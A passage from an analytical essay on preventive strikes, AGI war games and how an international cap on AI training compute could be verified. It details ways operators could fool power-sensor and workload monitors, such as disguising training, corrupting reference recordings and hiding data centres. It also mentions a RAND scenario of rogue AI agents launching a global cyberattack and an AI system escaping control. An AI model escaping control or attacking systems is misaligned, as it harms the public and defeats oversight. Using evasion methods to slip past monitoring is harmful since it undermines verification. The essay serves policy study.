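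Syria secretly built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel found out, and Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor in September 2007 before it could operate. President Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb it, because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or a public justification, but few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. The strike seems to have worked, but Syria had only one reactor to destroy.

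China was a harder target in the 1960s, and nobody attacked its nuclear plants. President Kennedy seriously considered an attack before China had a bomb, and his officials discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs and even small nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann says they held back partly because of the military consequences they expected. In August 1964 American intelligence analysts judged a Chinese test unlikely before the end of the year, and they expected the bomb to use plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb that October, so an attack based on their estimates might have hit the wrong plant.

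The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, during fighting on their border, when China had had nuclear weapons for five years. Although the Soviet Union did not go ahead, this counts against the idea, associated with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that strikes on nuclear-armed states are hard to imagine. By then China was building a plutonium plant inside a mountain near Chongqing, which shows that a state may start building underground before it has been attacked.

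Iran had tried both secrecy and inspection by 2025. It built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, and outsiders exposed the first in 2002 and the second in 2009. Inspectors later visited both, and before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, they could estimate that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Israel struck on 13 June, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, and American bombers hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later.

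Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence assessment, to one to two years, according to the Pentagon. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer check where the enriched uranium was. The strikes destroyed a good deal of equipment but also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme, so a government deciding whether to attack again would have had worse information than it had the first time.

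Secrecy had no simple effect in these cases. Neither inspection at Osirak nor concealment at al Kibar prevented an attack. In both cases, the attacker already assumed the worst and could do most of the damage at one site. Fuhrmann observed years before 2025 that Iran's many facilities made success less likely there. Secrecy mattered more after attacks, when both Iraq and Iran became harder to monitor. That is a poor result if the aim was to make sure they had no bomb.

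India and Pakistan eased their security dilemma by sharing information about their nuclear sites. Indira Gandhi had approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Pakistani officials had considered hitting Indian sites in return. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them. The lists may be incomplete, but both governments decided, despite their distrust, that sharing this information made them safer.

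### War games about AI

Strategists have long used games to study nuclear war because they have no real one to observe. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security, describes what these games produce as human data, meaning a record of how people with particular experience judge an uncertain situation under pressure.

RAND has built a set of games around AGI. Rich Girven reports 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. Each session takes two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players. He says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

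*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario that comes close to the problem of a closed rival. The players advise the American president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. Everything the players knew about the Chinese programme came from the intelligence reports, and they had to decide whether its timetable was technically believable.

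The players disagreed about what to do, and their disagreements followed what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it might make a crisis with China more dangerous, and were ready to bypass normal government procedure to get it. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many players wanted to help American companies with capital, looser energy rules or access to classified data. RAND's work on preventive attack also gives leaders' beliefs about AGI a large role. Better intelligence alone would probably not have settled the argument, since everyone had read the same reports.

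The players also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether an AGI breakthrough would bring a lasting advantage, which would be hardest if the breakthrough came from a closed foreign programme. All of these players were on the American side, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would have reacted to their recommendations.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "Robot Insurgency" describes another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Over four runs, a central need was to work out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A government that knows little about its rival's systems would struggle to tell an accident in the rival's laboratory from an attack the rival had ordered.

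A game with both American and Chinese players shows the spiral more directly, although AI was not its main subject. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The Chinese players could see what the Americans did and still misread it, so the misunderstanding hardly depended on secrecy about weapons. One game is only an anecdote, but it gives some reason to doubt that governments will understand each other once they can see more.

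Intelligence Rising is probably the longest-running AI war game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had not worked. He and his colleagues find the board game version more instructive than the online version.

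Gruetzemacher and other organisers reviewed 43 games held over four years. Teams hacked each other constantly, mostly to steal secrets, and found cooperation difficult. Governments and the public were usually still dealing with the last generation of AI when the next one arrived. The gains tended to go to several winners instead of one, which is some evidence against the idea that whoever comes first gains everything. But these patterns come from what the organisers remembered and agreed was typical, so they are closer to impressions than to measured results. The organisers also designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, which may affect which dangers appear in it.

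War games can reveal a path to war that nobody had thought of, or show that a plan depends on information that its users won't have. They cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the designers choose the crisis, the selection of players affects which beliefs are represented, and players don't face the consequences of a war they start. Even without these problems, there would be too few runs to estimate the probability well. An outcome that never occurred in six independent runs could still have a true probability of up to about 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 43 runs the limit falls to about 7 per cent, which is still far too high if the outcome is a nuclear war.

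### Where AI departs from these cases

Governments set the military budgets in Wallace's list and ran most of the nuclear programmes that others bombed, but companies build most of the leading AI models. In Two Moonshots, news of an American breakthrough came from a firm that wanted something from the officials who had to judge whether the news was true. A foreign intelligence service would have the same problem with less access to the firm, and it could not easily tell a company guarding its trade secrets from a state hiding a weapon. But companies have to sell products, and a rival can learn more from a product on the market than from an enrichment hall inside a mountain.

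A build-up is harder to interpret when the technology has civilian value. Battleships bring in no revenue, so naval races strain budgets and give governments a reason to negotiate, whereas AI can pay for itself. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI would not automatically produce national power, but treats economic growth as one way it might. A country can therefore increase its AI spending by far more than Diehl's 8 per cent a year with no hostile aim. Researchers who applied his rule to AI would probably find races between allies, and a rival that treated rising investment as a warning would be constantly alarmed.

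Bombing a large data centre would also do more collateral damage than Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak. Osirak was a research reactor that didn't supply electricity to homes, while a large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and customers in the attacker's own country. That should make governments more reluctant to bomb one than Israel was to bomb Osirak.

The nuclear record is a poor guide to what an attack on an AI programme would achieve, because AI models can be copied. Israel could set back Iraq's nuclear programme by destroying a single reactor, because Iraq had no spare. AI developers have spare copies of their models. The nearest nuclear equivalent is Iran's enriched uranium, which was compact enough to move and was lost track of by inspectors. A state that has fallen behind in AI may also find it easier to copy the leading state's work than to bomb it.

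Israel also had a deadline for attacking Osirak. Bombing a reactor after it has started up can spread radioactive material, so Israel had reason to act before startup but not much earlier. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold of this kind in AI. Without a deadline, a government may keep postponing an attack until it is too late, or strike early because it cannot tell how much time is left.

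## What transparency reveals and what it costs

A government that cannot tell how advanced its rival's AI is may attack too early. The rival could try to prevent this by disclosing what its AI can do, how much computing power it has, how it keeps its systems safe, what has gone wrong with them and what it intends to do with them. But every disclosure reaches several audiences, and information that calms one government may frighten another or help it catch up.

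### What each disclosure does

| | Whom it may reassure | Whom it may alarm | What a rival could copy or exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | A rival that had feared worse | A rival that learns it is losing | Knowledge of which approaches work |
| **Computing power** | A rival that suspects a secret sprint | A rival that cannot match the build-up | The location of sites worth attacking |
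| **Safety practices** | Anyone an accident could harm | A rival that finds the precautions thin | The methods themselves |
| **Incidents** | A rival that might mistake an accident for an attack | A rival that concludes nobody is in control | Ways to cause the same failure |
| **Intentions** | A rival that fears domination, if it believes the promise | Allies that rely on the state's strength | Almost nothing |

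Disclosing capabilities calms a rival only if the truth is less frightening than what the rival had assumed. An accurate count of Soviet missiles would have spared the Americans their false fear of a missile gap, but an honest report that a programme is about to pull ahead could give a rival a reason to attack it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He admits that the American government has little influence over this, because companies that want investment have strong reasons to oversell it. He also warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

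A rival can learn little from figures on computing power about how to build a better model, but a good deal about how to fight a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists the records an inspector might request to check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit: the number of chips, how they are connected, how heavily the owner uses them and what passes over the network. The same records could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

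Safety practices are probably the least risky thing for rival states to share, since each side gains if the other has fewer accidents. Sharing them still carries some risk, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Incident reports are riskier. A government that learns quickly that a rival's system has escaped control is less likely to mistake the damage for an attack, but a detailed account of the failure may help someone cause it again.

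A state may also worry about what transparency will reveal to its allies. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low (Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Ministers feared that France, which Britain had promised to defend against a German attack, would notice the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop relying on the promise.

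### Why arms control is rare

Rival states could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argue that states refuse such access because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also show inspectors how to attack it.

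In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each round the first state may spend k on secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ. The watching state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one becomes obvious. An agreement saves the two states a total of S in arming or fighting, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. The other state would gain G by arming successfully. Leaving out a discount for delay, it will keep the agreement if

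(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left-hand side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose S is 8, G is 100 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch about 47 per cent of failed attempts if a round of secret work has a 5 per cent chance of success, and about 86 per cent if the chance is 8 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

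The security requirement limits how much inspection an agreement can allow. The more the inspectors see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens when inspection catches 60 per cent of failed attempts. An agreement is then possible if secret work has a 5 per cent chance of success, but not if the chance is 8 per cent.

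Sometimes states can verify an agreement well enough with spies and satellites, without any inspection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships, which took years to build and were nearly impossible to hide. The same powers never agreed on limits for air forces, because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers and only inspectors could have tracked the change.

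Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some level of it would always make an agreement possible, even if the arming state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. This is encouraging for AI, but they assume that a single round of secret work rarely succeeds, so the watching state has time to react. If the chance of success in the example were 9 per cent, even perfect monitoring would only just be enough. An AI programme that could move from its first violation to a large lead within weeks might not leave enough time. Daley points out that detecting a banned training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides no warning.

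### Iraq before the 2003 war

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and had none of these weapons left, though it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. The United States could not verify this from outside. Iraq had concealed the progress of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders learned of most of its biological weapons programme only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

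Thorough weapons inspections in Iraq would have had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors occurred at sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes.

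Coe and Vaynman think that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the war if inspection had not endangered Saddam's regime. This seems too confident, because Washington may have had other reasons to want Saddam gone, and Iraq did intend to rearm. But the case shows that the danger of being inspected depends on what the inspecting government is planning. If the United States adopted the sabotage policy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, it could use any inventory of data centres that China gave American inspectors to choose targets.

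### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that this trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. It is worse when outsiders cannot tell military uses from civilian ones (low distinguishability), because they then have to inspect more closely. It is also worse when a state uses the technology widely in its economy and armed forces (high integration), because an inspector is then likely to see more unrelated secrets.

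Long-range missiles in silos are easy to recognise and have few other uses, so the Cold War superpowers could rely on satellites to verify limits on them. Nuclear technology is harder to interpret, since a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs. But it is mostly confined to its own sites, so IAEA inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the country's army. Warships are part of a large maritime industry but look different from merchant ships. Cyber weapons and modern satellites are hard to classify and widely used, and attempts to limit them have mostly failed.

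Vaynman and Volpe place AI with cyber weapons and satellites in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. To check what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

Governments can change how recognisable a technology is, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s, American and Soviet missiles had much the same launch sites as space rockets. The two governments then moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made the missiles easy to distinguish from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe hope that a cartel of leading states and companies could deliberately make military AI easier to recognise.

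One of Vaynman and Volpe's assumptions already looks too optimistic. In 2025 they expected companies to keep publicising their breakthroughs because publicity is good for business. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld cryptography findings from the public while they consulted the American government, which had also begun to intervene in the release of models. If this continues, outsiders will see less of AI's progress than Vaynman and Volpe expected.

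### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think states could agree not to build superintelligence. Building it with current methods would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can find. Superintelligence is also not yet part of any country's economy, because nobody has built it. States could protect their other secrets by keeping the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI. Because a race would be so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman expect states to tolerate losing some sensitive information.

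Their argument about size is stronger than their argument about integration. Superintelligence may not exist yet, but the chips, engineers and methods that might produce it already serve other purposes. Daley notes that a single cluster of chips may support commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The size of a training run also reveals little about its purpose, so an agreement would probably have to cover all the largest runs, including very profitable ones.

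Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could distribute training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Distribution is the smaller problem, because a developer that spreads a run over 20 sites still needs roughly as many chips and as much electricity as before, and inspectors can add them up. But collecting this evidence exposes more secrets, since inspectors have to examine 20 sites instead of one and, if several companies or countries are involved, work out whose run it is.

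More efficient training is a greater problem for monitoring, because it removes the evidence that a run is taking place. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, and a cluster of that size would attract much less attention. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, which involves no new training run to detect.

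The reply to Vaynman and Volpe works for now, but probably not for long, because governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them. Both would then get some warning without having to stop training. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to sign, because the warning would help its rival respond.

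Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the information a state uses to check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. An analyst with good AI could combine routine reports on chip use with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to infer when a laboratory will finish its next model. Daley expects that a state that fears this will report less, and that its rival, now less certain, will demand more access. Something similar happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

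### Relying on an outside monitor

The same trade-off can affect companies that have no military enemies. Suppose an AI company lets outside testers study its internal data and publish an estimate of how fast its models are improving. If the most informative evidence would also help competitors catch up, the company has good reason to remove it before publication. Readers then cannot check the estimate.

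The testers' access would still be useful because they could check whether the company's own reports were accurate. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could similarly ease the trade-off between states by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on an American organisation's summary of evidence that an American company had withheld. If the summary showed that the company was speeding up, the official would have cause for alarm but could not see how far the acceleration might go.

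### Promising not to dominate

A state can also try to reassure its rival about what it will do with its AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. They call using such an advantage to destroy a country's independence "trampling".

This promise is hard to believe, like any rising state's, because today's penalties for breaking it might no longer matter by the time the United States had to keep it. Great power may also tempt leaders who made the promise sincerely to break it. Patell and Guest show how much doubt about future American intentions a rival can tolerate. If the rival would lose c in a preventive war and V if it were trampled, it will hold back from war as long as it thinks the chance of being trampled is no more than c/V. If c is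 20 and V is 100, the limit is 20 per cent.

How convincing the promise has to be depends on what else the rival believes. If Beijing is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it has to believe that the chance of Washington using that advantage is 20 per cent or less. But suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it. Beijing will then hold back even if it sees a two-in-three chance that Washington would use the advantage. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint could work at realistic levels of uncertainty, especially if the rival expects to catch up eventually. The calculation also implies that a state that proves how far ahead it is will need a more convincing promise.

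Some expensive gestures would not show that the United States intends restraint. If it paid a large sum that it could never recover, or accepted a permanent expense, an aggressive government would be as willing to pay as a restrained one. The aggressive government would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war, because it could dominate its rivals later. A credible commitment has to impose a penalty only if the United States breaks its word, and the penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but voters might forgive a president who broke it to their benefit, and a dominant country might no longer care what foreigners thought.

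The United States could give itself more to lose from attacking another country by depositing many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest see two main weaknesses. A deposit that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and the United States might take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its adversary at the same time.

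The United States could also try to make it impossible to use its models to trample on other countries' sovereignty. Developers might write respect for that sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, or use special hardware to keep models from gaining certain abilities. But developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests. Even a model that never helped design a weapon might make discoveries that people turned into one, or help build a successor without the same limits.

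Weapons could also be built with limits on when or where they work. An "active shield" could fire only after an enemy attack. Its owner would have a reason to make it register a false attack, and the enemy would have a reason to keep it from detecting a real one. A missile that disabled itself on crossing a certain border would be easier to trust, because it would only have to detect its location. Patell and Guest also discuss switches that would cut the power to American military data centres if the United States struck first, though a false alarm could be disastrous.

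Changing American institutions would require no new inventions. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Defense Department could tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a similar law might not cover an attack with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end sooner. New rules for such weapons might also lead China to think the United States was close to having them.

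Regular talks are weaker evidence, since a state can give assurances whatever it intends, but diplomats can renew them as leaders change and find out whether the other side believes them. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of the less speculative measures would be enough, though several together might be. They concede that restraint is hardest to demonstrate to a rival that is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wants to use it, which is also the rival most likely to attack. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the stronger measures today, because it would have to give up part of its sovereignty.

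They leave open how China could make similar promises, which would be harder in some ways because it has no independent legislature to hold its leaders to them. In either country, many of the stronger measures would still require outsiders to look inside the programme. China could not rely on a limit built into American models unless it knew that the United States had no other models hidden.

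## How compliance could be verified

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month and 10,000 in a little under ten months. A lower limit is harder to check because a cheat needs fewer chips to exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a firm limit on training. The lowest limit was 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month, and the highest was 10²⁷.

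*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each state declares its large computing sites and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened as described and complied with the agreement, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state has no large hidden stock of chips. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

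| Method | What it can detect | How it can fail | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry and location checks** | Chips that are not where their owner declared them | Older chips may be missing from the registry; disconnected chips cannot answer | Where a country keeps its computing power | Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s |
| **Satellites and electricity records** | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Small, buried or disguised sites | Little that rivals cannot already see, apart from the electricity records | In use |
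| **Power sensors** | Training at a site that declared none | Disguised training; tampering with the reference recordings | When and how hard the chips are working | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| **Network taps and sealed logs** | Data leaving a site that match no declared work | Drives that someone carries out by hand | Fingerprints of the data, and samples inside a secure facility | Designs |
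| **Re-running samples** | False descriptions of declared work | Work that nobody declared | Models and data, to a protected computer | Published methods, but no computing site that both states trust |
| **Security features in chips** | Unapproved work on the chip itself | Hacking; hidden flaws from the supplier | Very little, if the features work | On sale, but probably not secure enough |
| **On-site inspection** | Missing or extra chips, unexplained cables | Inspectors can enter only the sites they know about | Layout, staff and unrelated secret work | Usable as soon as states consent |
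| **Interviews, whistleblowers, spies** | Any kind of breach | A few loyal insiders can keep a secret | Whatever the sources happen to know | Usable now |

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to register because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. The registry would also have to include China's own chips, which are a small share of the supply but probably the hardest for Americans to monitor. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

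Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for most of the rest, but perhaps a million would still have no known owner. Some are in China illegally. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include chips that the United States had tried to keep out, so Washington might have to offer an amnesty to get one.

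A trusted server can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if somebody has copied the secret key it uses to sign replies. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre in Washington, told Tavenner that he and his colleagues had compared this method with physical, postal and video inspections, satellite positioning and other ways to locate chips. Only physical inspection and timed replies met their standards, and timed replies were at least as cost-effective as physical inspection in all of more than 10 million simulated cases.

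In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the location checks in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could carry out the checks. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that engineers have already demonstrated timed replies on H100s. The bill would help Americans track chips they sell abroad, but under a treaty Chinese officials would want the same information about data centres in Texas.

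Inspectors would still have to visit declared sites to compare the chips with the registry, but they could check a sample. If a fraction p of the chips is missing and inspectors look for k chips at random, the chance that they notice is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 2 per cent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 150 have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that some are gone. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so sampling suits very large data centres. It also limits how many unrelated secrets the inspectors see.

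### Working out what the chips are doing

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. A model in training processes some data, works out how to correct its errors and then updates its weights, which briefly lowers the power draw. A model that is only answering questions doesn't update its weights, so it doesn't produce this dip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software correctly identified the work as training, ordinary AI use or something else 97 per cent of the time.

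Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed small updates to a few of the model's weights with a lot of question-answering. Software with no prior examples of this disguise detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a test for the dip in power. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

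Inspectors cannot foresee every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. On one chip it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours. But the operator can sabotage it by secretly training a model while the inspectors make their reference recordings. Ninety seconds of training, added to about 28 minutes of honest work, completely hid one kind of disguised training. The inspectors would have had no warning, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training correctly.

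A treaty might not allow a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. The chips in a large training run calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. From five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator who varied the work in each cycle could hide up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise roughly doubled the computing power needed for training, and at worst nearly quadrupled it. These results are encouraging, but nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm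 could cause false alarms.

Power is a worse guide to how much computing a machine has done. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on its voltage, the format and values of the numbers, and where the chip stores them, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia's older A100 chips in which an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity while using no more energy than the declared work could explain. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions, the most it could hide fell to about 6 per cent. If these percentages applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the higher figure, and in six or seven months at the lower one. Power meters alone would therefore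 not be enough to enforce the cap.

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes hashes of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to anybody. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Each side can check the hashes for itself, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

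Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the site by cable, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a drive, and the device would do nothing about models that the operator uses only inside the site.

Inspectors can check whether declared work happened by repeating part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. The provider divides the model into blocks and records what passes between them, and the customer recomputes a few blocks on protected hardware and compares the results. Treaty inspectors could do something similar with far less computation than repeating a whole run. However, AI calculations do not always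 give identical results when repeated, so a small mismatch may not indicate cheating. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheater might design data and code to pass the test.

Security features built into chips could also help verify compliance. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software, and some have confidential computing, which lets outsiders run an agreed test on data they can't read. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies that were forbidden for years to sell it the best ones.

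Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon verification could be ready. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and say cheats will probably be able to get round the technical methods until there is much more research.

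### Hidden data centres

None of these devices can monitor a site that inspectors do not know about. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. But a site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found on supermarkets and hospitals, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which a program used satellite images to detect every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. They admit that this is a single study, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

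Researchers without secret sources have already located many AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But most of the owners were not trying to hide their sites. Epoch AI also admits, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it.

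Electricity records can help reveal a data centre, since it draws a large and steady load day and night. But so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could also build a power station for it or falsify the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

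A state could try to hide AI chips from treaty verification by putting them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that supplying 100,000 underwater chips with power and cooling would be quite feasible, but that repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults interrupted the work about every three hours, and many such faults need a technician to replug or clean a part by hand. A state could install many spares instead. The site would be hard to detect once it was running, but building it would require large pressure vessels and one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable cable-laying ships, which rivals can track. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

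The danger from a hidden site depends on the cap on computation. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 hidden chips would need nearly ten months to exceed it, which leaves some time to find them through satellites, spies and defectors. With a limit of 10²⁴, the same site could break the rule in three days. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think rogue data centres are so hard to detect that inspectors should concentrate on tracking the chips.

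### Insiders and spies

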